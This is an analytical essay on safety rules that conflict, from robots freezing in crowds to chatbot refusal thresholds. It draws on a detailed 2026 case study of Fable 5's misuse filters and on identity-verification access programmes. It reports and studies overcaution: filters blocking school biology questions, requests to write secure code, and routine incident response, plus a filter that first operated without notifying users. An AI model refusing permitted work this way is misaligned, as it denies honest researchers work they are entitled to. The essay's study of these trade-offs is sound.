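A robot may be between two others approaching from opposite sides. To stay clear of the one on the left, it might have to accelerate to the right by at least 0.6 metres per second squared, and to stay clear of the one on the right, to the left by at least 0.6. If its maximum acceleration is 1 metre per second squared, it can do either but not both. Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, prove that three robots can satisfy every pairwise rule and still be in a state from which no set of commands keeps them all far enough apart. Each rule assumes that the middle robot can use its full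 braking power to avoid one neighbour, but it can't do that for both neighbours at the same time.

A designer might add a safety margin by making the rules assume weaker brakes than the robots have. Wu and colleagues show that no fixed margin is enough for every team. If the rules count on a share θ of the real braking power, conflicts can still occur in a row of *m* robots whenever

θ(*m* − 1) > 1.

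With half the braking power in reserve, four robots are enough for a conflict. With nine-tenths in reserve, it takes twelve.

They also simulated a warehouse with eight robots and four people who ignored the robots. When the rules conflicted, the filter chose the command that broke them least, so robots breached the minimum distance instead of freezing. Breaches occurred in 22% of 40-second episodes with the filter and in every episode without it. Across their main scenarios, all 466 breaches began within a second of a conflict between rules. Most were shallow, with a median intrusion of 10% to 17% of the required distance. With 32 robots, 70% of episodes had a breach, but that warehouse was also four times as large. Four independent copies of the small warehouse would have at least one breach in about 63% of episodes, so most of the increase comes from having more robots to observe.

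A stricter filter that treated every load as hazardous reduced breaches from 22% to 16% of episodes, but the robots made only 66% as many ordinary deliveries.

A controller can sometimes avoid a conflict between its safety rules by predicting it. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, simulated four drones that had to stay at least 10 metres apart and within radio range of one another while flying to a ship. For each possible command, their method measures how much room is left under the rule closest to being broken. The margin is the largest of these values, so it is positive as long as some command satisfies every rule with room to spare. The controller predicts the margin half a second ahead and changes course if it is getting too small.

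In the harder of two tasks, the standard filter ran out of permitted commands in all 20 trials. The new controller first intervened one to two seconds before that point and completed all 20. In the easier task, with the ship 10% closer, it never intervened, so the extra caution did not hinder the drones. But the drones did not have to deal with unpredictable people, and looking one step ahead may not be enough in a crowd.

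Designers can also look for conflicts before using a filter. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives an exact test for one kind of safety rule, but rules that pass it separately may still be incompatible. *From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (Mousavi, Tan and Ames, 2026) gives conditions under which checking the corners of a region of states is enough to guarantee that the rules are compatible throughout it.

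A robot can get stuck even when its safety rules are compatible. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), a simulated system had to get past several obstacles. The safety filter always had a safe command available, but together with the original controller it created three places short of the goal where the system would get stuck. Training the controller with the filter in place removed all three.

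### Ways to unfreeze a robot

A robot can try to avoid places where it would freeze. In *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020), the robot predicts where nearby pedestrians will be a moment later, draws a boundary around those who could block it, and turns early by the smallest angle that avoids the area. In a simulated corridor with 15 pedestrians, it reached its goal without a collision in 60% of attempts, while three older methods did so in 10% to 40%. When a single person walked up to the robot from three metres away and stopped in front of it, the older methods froze every time, while Frozone never did.

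But that test involved only one pedestrian. When the crowd is denser than one person per square metre, the system switches to a separate collision-avoidance program trained by trial and error. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues say they cannot eliminate freezing unless people cooperate.

*HiCrowd* (2026) has the robot follow a group of people already moving towards its goal. This reduced freezing in tests based on recorded pedestrian data, where other methods got stuck in dense oncoming streams of people. The method depends on finding a suitable group to follow.

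Learned programs can now handle denser simulated crowds. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained one with 11 to 16 pedestrians in an area of nine square metres, then tested it with up to 21, or 2.33 people per square metre. In the densest crowd, it reached its goal without touching anyone in 86.4% of runs. A standard geometric method, which froze more often, did so in 74.8% even though it had everyone's exact position and speed, and two older learned methods did so in 12% or less. The new program reached its goal in more than 98% of runs overall, so it rarely froze, but in about one run in eight it hit someone on the way.

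Learned programs may also fail abruptly in crowds denser than those they trained on. Zhang and colleagues limited how many neighbours their program took as input, so that extra people would not activate inputs it had never used in training. Without that limit, the program did just as well with 15 pedestrians, succeeding 94.8% of the time. Its success rate fell to 25.4% with 17 pedestrians and 2% with 21, a failure that tests at the training densities would not have revealed.

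Another approach is to relax the safety rules when they leave the robot no permitted command. *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) requires the worst share β of possible outcomes to be safe on average. A smaller β is stricter because the average covers only the very worst cases. At each step, the robot uses the smallest β that leaves at least one permitted command, up to a fixed cap. It is therefore strict in open space and accepts more risk only where strict rules would stop it. This means it accepts the most risk in the densest crowds, where there are the most people to hit. The cap limits that risk, but the robot can still freeze if no command is permitted even at the cap.

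### Whether stopping is safe

Freezing is nearly harmless for a slow robot in a cafeteria, and the researchers there relied on an emergency stop themselves. It is riskier when others are moving fast or not paying attention. When a robot in the warehouse simulation came too close to a person or another robot, 56% to 68% of the time it was not moving towards them as the breach began, and the other party had closed the gap. The simulated people never gave way, so the figure is probably too high for attentive adults, but it may be realistic for someone backing out of a lift with a trolley.

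Sathyamoorthy and colleagues likewise warn that a robot that halts or wavers back and forth in a crowd may end up in a collision. People also find a motionless robot hard to interpret, as Trautman and colleagues noticed. It could be switched off, or it could be waiting for them to pass. Their cooperative robot turned on the spot while looking for a way out, which made its intentions easier to read. (One customer worked out what it was doing and kept moving round to stay in front of it.)

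A stopped machine takes up space that others need. Waymo's waiting cars added to congestion in San Francisco, and a robot stuck in a hospital corridor could delay a patient being wheeled to surgery. Stopping is a safe fallback only where others can see the robot and get around it, which becomes harder as crowding increases. Not all systems have a safe state to stop in.

### Who bears the risk when others must give way

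A robot that expects people to make room for it can get through denser crowds, but it may hit them if it is wrong. Trautman rejected a model in which everyone gives way to the robot, because such a robot would be obnoxious and possibly dangerous. In the joint model, the robot expects to give way as well. If somebody keeps walking straight at it, the observations gradually outweigh its expectation of cooperation, and it goes round them.

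This answers only part of the objection, because the robot learns that a person won't move by getting closer to them, which exposes the people who fail to react to the most risk. They may not have seen it. In the cafeteria, customers hardly noticed the first version of the robot at densities above 0.3 people per square metre, so the researchers had to build it up to roughly the size of a human torso and give it a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Signs at the doors also warned people about the robot, and an operator stayed within a few metres, which probably changed how the crowd behaved. A robot without these advantages might get less cooperation.

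The experiment measured near-collisions and how long the robot took. It did not measure how often customers had to step aside, or whether the robot stepped aside as often for them, so a planner could score well by making customers give way slightly too often. *Frozone* scores robots partly on whether they pass behind people instead of cutting in front of them, which captures some of this burden.

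People in crowds rely on each other to give way, so it would be odd to forbid a robot from ever relying on people in the same way. The case for allowing this reliance is strongest for a slow, light and conspicuous robot among adults who can see it. With a forklift, or among hospital patients who can't move quickly, the designer has less reason to expect cooperation and a mistake does more damage. In those settings, the robot may have to keep to a separate route or wait until the corridor is clear.

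## Where to set the threshold for refusing, and what knowing the user changes

A robot that waits for a hospital corridor to clear loses time, and its designer accepts the delay because hitting a patient would be worse. The designer of a chatbot's filter has to weigh how bad it is to refuse a harmless request against how bad it is to answer a harmful one. If an answer could do enough damage, it can be right to refuse a request that is almost certainly harmless.

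### Two ways for refusals to be badly calibrated

Refusal calibration is how well a system's refusals match the real risk of the requests it receives. It depends on correctly estimating the probability that a request is harmful, and on setting a threshold that reflects how bad it is to refuse a harmless request compared with answering a harmful one.

The estimates are calibrated if, among all the requests to which a detector gives a 1% probability of harm, about one in 100 is harmful. Raw scores are often miscalibrated because developers train detectors on far more harmful examples than real traffic contains. Suppose half the training examples were harmful. A score of 0.1 then means that nine out of ten training examples with that score were harmless. In traffic with one harmful request for every 999 harmless ones, a request with the same score has about a 0.01% probability of being harmful,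 roughly 900 times lower than the score.

A detector with perfect estimates will still refuse the wrong requests if the threshold is wrong. Engineers can correct bad estimates with better data, but the threshold depends on how bad it is to refuse a harmless request compared with allowing a harmful one, and sensible people using the same detector can disagree about that.

Calibration is hard to check when harm is rare. If each of 3,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, there will be three harmful ones on average, but about 5% of the time there will be none. Reviewers also often can't tell from the text alone which requests were harmful.

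### Deriving the threshold from the costs

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *C*_block the cost of refusing a harmless request and *C*_miss the cost of answering a harmful one. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Answering then has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_miss, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_block. Refusing is cheaper when

*p* × *C*_miss > (1 − *p*) × *C*_block,

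which is the same as

*p* > *C*_block / (*C*_block + *C*_miss).

If answering a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the filter should refuse any request whose probability of being harmful is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Suppose one in every 200 requests of a certain kind is harmful. Refusing all 200 means 199 wrongful refusals, while answering them all lets through one harmful request, which is as bad as 1,000 wrongful refusals. The filter should therefore refuse all 200. The ratio, here 1,000, is also the largest number of harmless requests worth refusing to stop one harmful request.

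Refusing a large share of requests can therefore be correct, given the harms assumed for wrong answers and wrong refusals. If 90% of a profession's requests are of this kind, the filter should refuse 90% of what the profession asks, and 99.5% of those refusals will be false alarms, meaning that the user was honest. It is less clear that these false alarms are over-refusals, since under the same assumptions the system was right to refuse.

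Anthropic defended Fable 5's biology filter, which blocked almost all biology at launch, by explaining that it expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic didn't specify in its explanation how much worse a miss is than a wrongful block, but the choice to block implies a ratio. If a company knowingly refuses requests that are harmless 9,999 times in 10,000, it is acting as if missing a harmful request is at least about 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

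To justify blocking the high-school biology exam questions in the small test described earlier, the ratio would have to be absurdly high. More likely, the filter's estimates were wrong because it couldn't tell those questions from dangerous ones. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules in more detail and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use research (work that could be used for good or harm). If Anthropic weighed the two kinds of error correctly, a crude filter was better than none at launch, but improving it later removed most of the refusals.

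### Whether the costs are right

The harm assigned to a miss is the hardest number to defend. In 2025, TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that the company was narrowly targeting the most harmful misuses. A year later, it was blocking nearly a whole field of science. Anthropic says the risk had grown because Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* responds that the company makes strong claims about biological risk while showing little public evidence of biological competence. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrongful block, rather than 1,000 times, the threshold rises to 1%, and the filter should answer requests that are harmless 199 times in 200.

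*C*_miss should also include only the harm that a refusal would prevent, which is usually less than the full damage of an attack. One answer rarely provides everything an attacker needs, and an attacker who is refused may rephrase the request. If half of attackers who are refused succeed that way, refusing prevents only half the harm, and the threshold should be about twice as high. In SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks says such protections slow attackers down but are unlikely to stop those with the most time, resources and motivation. If he is right, refusals mostly stop weaker attackers, who would have done less damage.

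Refusing a request prevents little if an attacker can get the same answer elsewhere. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter for Fable 5 is therefore meant to stop the model from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. The company treats vulnerabilities that existing tools can already find as low-risk. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) also takes into account what existing tools can find. For example, a jailbreak that made a model discover Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a common piece of software, would have been severe in December 2021, when the flaw became public. It would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

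A threshold that is right when a model is released can become too strict as other tools catch up. According to SC Media, Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that other companies could release comparable models with fewer protections within six to 12 months. But if three companies each release a capability because they expect the other two to do so, attackers get it from all three. The relevant comparison is between what attackers could get if a company provides the capability and what they could get if it refuses, including any effect its refusal has on the other companies.

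Designers can easily set *C*_block too low because the losses fall on other people. A company sees the refused request but not the drug that someone might have developed with the answer. According to the critical essay, limits on AI in the laboratory sciences could hold back the discovery of new therapies for decades.

In cybersecurity, wrongly refusing a request can do as much damage as helping an attacker, because the refusal may leave a flaw unfixed that an attacker then uses. Even if helping an attacker does ten times as much damage as a wrongful refusal, a filter should refuse only when the chance that a request is malicious is above 9%, so it should answer most borderline requests. SC Media reported complaints about Fable 5 from two security researchers. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said it rejected anything tangentially related to cybersecurity, even reading a blog post, and Matt Suiche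 said that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. Refusing to write secure code may make software easier to attack.

A fallback reduces *C*_block, which justifies more blocking. If a weaker model provides 80% of the value of the better answer, a wrongful block loses only a fifth as much value, and the threshold in the example drops from 0.1% to 0.02%. This reduction doesn't apply to a specialist who already had the weaker model and came for the better one. A single threshold for everyone is based on the average loss, which can be far below the loss to the people the filter blocks most.

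### How researchers measure over-refusal

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) created *XSTest*, an early test of over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts, many of which use alarming words in harmless ways, and 200 unsafe prompts. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to produce 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, including about 1,000 especially hard ones. It also has 600 toxic prompts. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

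Newer work has moved towards subjects where a request's wording alone doesn't show whether it is harmful. *FalseReject* (2025) has about 16,000 prompts in 44 categories, and its tests of 29 models found that over-refusal persisted. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) tested safeguards for AI in biological research at several levels of strictness. At one level, they caught 60% of harmful requests and flagged 6.7% of harmless ones. A stricter level resisted jailbreaks better but raised more false alarms.

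Such tests are good for comparing two models, or two versions of a filter, on identical prompts. They also reveal specific faults, such as a reaction to the word "kill". They can't show how often a system refuses harmless requests in real use, because their designers chose difficult prompts. The real rate also depends on how common such prompts are in the traffic, which varies greatly between professions.

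The way designers select prompts can also distort comparisons. *OR-Bench* built its hard set from prompts that several leading models had refused, so those models were bound to do badly on it, while a new model with different weaknesses may look better than it is. A test that checks only for refusals will also count a fallback as a success, because the user still gets an answer when a filter diverts the request to a weaker model.

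Test designers label a prompt harmless after reading its text, without knowing who would send it. A request that comes from an honest person 199 times in 200 will normally get that label, so the test counts every refusal as a mistake, even if answering the one dishonest request would do more harm than refusing the other 199. A high refusal rate on such a test is good evidence that a filter obstructs honest users, but showing that the threshold is wrong also requires some estimate of who is asking and of the harm done by refusing honest users and by answering dishonest ones.

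Companies can partly fill the gap by having experts review a random sample of refused requests from real traffic, sorted by type of work. This gives the actual number of refusals in each profession. The experts will still have trouble telling honest users from attackers who copy their wording.

### How verification changes the odds

Users' claims about themselves in a chat help little, since an attacker can also write "I am a security researcher". Anthropic says legitimate hacking differs from harmful hacking in who is doing it and with what authorisation. It therefore planned to block penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy.

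The effect of verification is easiest to see with odds. Suppose there is one attacker for every 1,000 honest people among those asking about a subject. This is the prior, the odds before anyone considers the particular request. If a request is 20 times likelier to come from an attacker than from an honest user, the odds that this one is malicious are

(1 / 1,000) × 20 = 1 / 50.

When a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a wrongful block, the filter should refuse anything with odds above 1 to 1,000, so it refuses this request. Now suppose there is only one attacker for every 100,000 honest people among verified users. The same request has odds of

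(1 / 100,000) × 20 = 1 / 5,000,

and the filter should answer it. The request, the detector and the costs are the same for both users.

The results for *A Biosecurity Agent* show how much the prior matters. At the level that caught 60% of harmful requests and flagged 6.7% of harmless ones, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by about 9, and no flag multiplies them by about 0.43. The table combines these figures with assumed priors and the same cost ratio of 1,000.

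| Odds of malice before the request | Probability of harm if flagged | Probability of harm if not flagged | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 8.2% | 0.43% | Refuse everything |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.04% | Refuse flagged requests |
| 1 to 100,000 | 0.009% | 0.0004% | Answer everything |

The filter is useful only in the middle row. In the first row, a request is too risky to answer even if the filter passes it, and in the last row, a request is safe enough to answer even if the filter flags it.

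Verification doesn't have to be perfect. In the first example, the prior probability that a user is an attacker has to fall from 1 in 1,000 to below 1 in 20,000, so an attacker must be at least 20 times less likely to pass the check than an honest person. If 60% of honest users pass, no more than 3% of attackers can. If attackers are 2,000 times more likely than honest users to make a particular request, the odds that even a verified user making it is an attacker are 1 to 50, and the filter should still refuse. Verified-access programmes therefore need some prohibitions that apply to everyone.

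### What the programmes offer and ask for

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the cybersecurity filters on the company's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
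| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Individuals show a government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details and describe their security work. Anthropic asks more of applicants in the higher tiers. Red Team Access requires background checks and company-controlled devices, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every Specialized Access application. This fits the cost rule, because a successful attack on a power grid would raise *C*_miss and lower the threshold, so a user would have to be more trustworthy to get the same answer. Anthropic forbids some uses, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, in every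 tier. Participants normally have to let the company keep their data so it can look for misuse.

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported, and now calls it Daybreak. Individuals and organisations can get Daybreak Blue, which covers defensive work such as malware analysis, but only approved organisations can get Daybreak Red, which covers advanced security testing. With Blue, models such as GPT-6 Sol refuse less, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. The strongest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a separate approval. Individuals go through a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, and OpenAI also requires a paid plan and a physical security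 key.

Programmes for biology have developed more slowly. In August 2026, Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus models while it set up an access programme with the US government. The resulting Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with safeguards that Anthropic describes as more permissive for biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. In describing the programme, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

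### Delay, identity checks and stored data

A company in the middle of a cyberattack can't wait two weeks for permission to analyse it. Applicants' experiences vary widely. Anthropic's filter blocked one researcher in the morning, and the company approved their application three hours later, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher says Anthropic approved them instantly, but OpenAI's programme turned them down even though they had passed its identity check, and its support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. OpenAI has also removed some individuals' access because of its own technical error and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

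People can apply before they need access, and one application covers many later requests. While Anthropic reviews an application for a higher tier, it also gives the applicant access to any lower tier they qualify for. These arrangements help a security team with steady work more than someone who needs one answer today.

Identity checks meant to deter dishonest users also create a privacy risk for honest ones. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* notes that the company may store ID scans and "facial geometry templates", which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. Anthropic's *Identity verification* says that an outside company, Persona, holds the ID and selfie, and that contracts limit Anthropic's partners to using the data for verification and preventing fraud. These contracts can't rule out a breach, and they don't help researchers who publish under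 a pseudonym for their own safety.

The required data retention is awkward for security firms, whose prompts may describe unfixed flaws in a client's systems. When it released Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models. In SC Media, Maor warned regulated organisations to check whether this fits their legal obligations. Anthropic's earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose agreements prevented the company from storing their data. Anthropic now admits those that have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, and plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Some monitoring is hard to avoid, because a user may turn malicious after passing a one-time identity check.

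### The people whom verification leaves out

Individuals can't get the top tiers from either company, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year and has two testers with certificates in offensive security, so a consultant who works alone doesn't qualify. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for security products in which customers can prompt the model themselves, and OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak in services for customers. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions.

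An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives some grounds for turning organisations away. Anthropic must be able to confirm an organisation's identity, and it considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These are sensible ways to estimate risk, but they count against some honest applicants because of where they are or whom they work for.

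People who can't get verified may be worse off than before the programme existed. Suppose there are 100,000 honest users and 100 attackers, so the prior is 1 to 1,000. If 80% of the honest users join the programme and no attackers do, the prior for everyone else rises to 1 to 200. Now take a request that an attacker is half as likely to send as an honest user. Before the programme, the odds that it came from an attacker were 1 to 2,000, and the filter allowed it. Outside the programme, the odds are now 1 to 400, and the filter should refuse it. A company that lowers its threshold for the general public after launching a verified programme may therefore be applying the cost rule correctly, even though this harms independent researchers and small firms.

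### Stolen accounts and dishonest experts

A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. Suppose that, for every 100,000 honest users of verified accounts, there is one dishonest account holder and ten intruders using stolen accounts. The prior then rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 9,000. The odds for the request in the earlier example become about 1 to 450, and the filter should refuse it again. This calculation may still be too optimistic, because a thief is more likely than most account holders to send dangerous requests. The risk of theft is a reason to use physical security keys, which are a nuisance for honest users but make accounts much harder to steal.

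Verified people can misuse their own accounts too. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. Scientific credentials are evidence of skill as well as honest intent, and a malicious expert can do more with an answer than a malicious amateur can. Suppose malice is 100 times rarer among verified users, but a miss does ten times as much harm. The threshold for refusing then falls to 1 to 10,000 odds of malice, and the verified user's request, at 1 to 5,000, is now too risky to answer.

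OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse and combines them with other safeguards. That is a fair reply if the checks make malicious users rare enough, but this is hard to confirm. If a company watched 10,000 verified users and found no attackers, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 3,300, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate was below the one in 20,000 that the example requires, the company would have to watch about 60,000 users, find no attackers, and be sure it hadn't missed one.

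## A case in detail: the misuse filters on Anthropic's Claude models in 2026

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic widened the misuse filters on its Claude models, later narrowed some of them, and then paused the public release of new frontier models. The company explained most of these steps, and outsiders ran their own tests. These sources make it possible to compare the average user's experience with that of a biologist or a security analyst.

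### Complaints about Opus 4.7

SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports that complaints from users of the coding agent Claude Code had risen sharply since October 2025. In April 2026, when Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4.7 model, users posted more than 30 complaints on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. They said the filter flagged ordinary software conversations, research on the structure of biological molecules, teaching material for cybersecurity labs and prompts in Russian. They also said that when people used the model through the API, the interface for other companies' software, the filter failed to recognise exemptions Anthropic had already granted.

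In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in the new settings for git hooks, which are small scripts that run automatically at events such as saving a new version of code. The filter blocked the request as a cybersecurity violation, and the error message linked to a form for requesting an exemption. In *Opus 4.7 is unusable*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, someone complained that the filter blocked every request. According to one reply, the new filters were noticeably stricter than those on Opus 4.6 and were flagging a lot of legitimate code. The suggested workaround was to switch to another model, such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

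The thirty complaints show which kinds of work were affected. They already include biology and security, both of which became much harder to do with the next model. The complaints are little help in estimating the false-positive rate, because people don't post a report when a request goes through.

### What Fable 5 blocked at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected organisations, but it adds extra filters. The filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a competing model ("distillation"), and the development of frontier language models.

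The response to a flagged request depended on how the user reached the model. Anthropic's own apps sent the request to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model, and told the user. The API refused it by default, according to the original model's system card, a report on its tests and safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). A false alarm therefore led to a somewhat weaker answer in the apps, but to no answer through the API unless the developer had set up a fallback.

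At launch, Anthropic said the filters acted in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it sets an upper limit on the total disruption. But the limit applies only to the average. If 4% of sessions were about biology, the filters could divert every one of them and the total could still be below 5%. In fact, Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries.

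Anthropic no longer trusted the narrower biology filters of its earlier models, partly because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research. Its models had also become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, which doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

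The filter for frontier AI development had a different problem: at first, it operated without notifying users. Anthropic's explanation, quoted in *11th June 2026* (Willison, 2026), was that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one, the company said, can be narrower and cause very few false positives. After criticism, Anthropic apologised and made the filter visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers (Fortune, 2026). If Anthropic is right, secrecy reduced false positives, but users can't report a false alarm they don't know about, so nobody outside the company could have checked how many there were.

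The system card also reports very low rates of over-refusal. Those tests measured the model's own responses on subjects such as user wellbeing and political bias, so they reveal little about a separate biology filter. A customer who read only that result would have had no reason to expect trouble with a school biology question.

### The safety margin and the four categories of cyber use

In cybersecurity, Anthropic tried to block only forbidden work, not the whole field. After a suspension in June, it returned Fable 5 to service with a new cyber filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, this filter flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic then published a list, in four categories, of what the filter was meant to block.

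| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing or repairing malware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that existing tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
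| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The fraction blocked in the third row is large because Anthropic set a larger safety margin for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. With this margin, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

Some harmless work closely resembles prohibited work. Taking malware apart to analyze it counts as benign, but debugging the same malware is prohibited, and both involve sending the model malicious code and asking how it works. A filter with a wide margin will probably block many requests from analysts too. Anthropic also acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading detection software, but it blocks these because attackers use them so often.

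The list can be used to sort complaints into mistakes and intended blocks. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 automatically diverted routine incident response, detection and basic forensic work. Incident response and log analysis are in the benign category, so those diversions were mistakes by Anthropic's standard. The refusal to "write secure code" that Matt Suiche reported was a mistake for the same reason.

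The filter is designed to block penetration testing, even when the tester has a signed contract, and Anthropic doesn't always count this as an error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later version, Fable 5.1, defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Under the usual definition, blocking any harmless request is a false positive, and an authorised penetration test is harmless. Anthropic could therefore eliminate false positives by its own definition while still blocking all authorised penetration testers.

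### What outsiders measured

The pseudonymous test mentioned earlier, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, sent 120 multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code. The questions came from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions for language models, with 15 from each of eight subjects. The filter blocked 43 of them, or 36%.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
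| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about which of taste, hearing and smell depend on detecting chemicals. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same set-up, so Fable 5's filters almost certainly caused the blocks.

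The rates for single subjects are rough, since 15 blocks out of 15 are consistent with a true rate anywhere above about 78%. The test's most striking result, that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, could be chance. If the filter treated the two subjects alike, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. The test also used the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random sample, and Anthropic can change the filter at any time. These limits cast little doubt on the main finding, because a filter that could reliably separate school biology from weapons research would not have blocked all 15 school biology questions.

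The zero for computer security is consistent with Lee's experience, because the questions tested knowledge, whereas Lee was doing practical work. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. Two tests of "cybersecurity" can therefore give opposite results, depending on the tasks they include.

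Vals AI also scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the filter had blocked, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted those questions as failures. Counting them as failures moved the model from second place to 94th.

If both scores come from the same set of answers, the filter blocked between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. The lower limit is the difference between the two scores, which is the share of questions that the filter blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. The upper limit is the share left after subtracting the 55.6% that Fable 5 itself answered correctly.

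The same change in scoring barely affected Vals AI's overall index of economically useful tasks, where the score went from 75.14% to 74.92%. A company choosing a model from the index alone would conclude that the filters hardly mattered, even though the GPQA Diamond results would lead a chemistry department to conclude that they made the model useless.

Artificial Analysis, another testing company, recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, Fable 5 refused about 35%. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the fallback rate was 100%, so the near-total blocking was not confined to biology. Anthropic's 5% figure is consistent with these results, because the tests contain far more science and difficult technical work than ordinary traffic does.

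Vals AI's higher score reflects what someone gets in an app with automatic fallback, and its lower score reflects what a program gets when it calls the API without fallback. Even the higher score can miss practical problems. In Agents' Last Exam, the system sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 in the middle of a task and recorded the change only in a separate log. In the MMLU test, each block produced an error message and no fallback answer. According to the test's report, one such error can halt a group of cooperating agents.

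### The corrections in August and September

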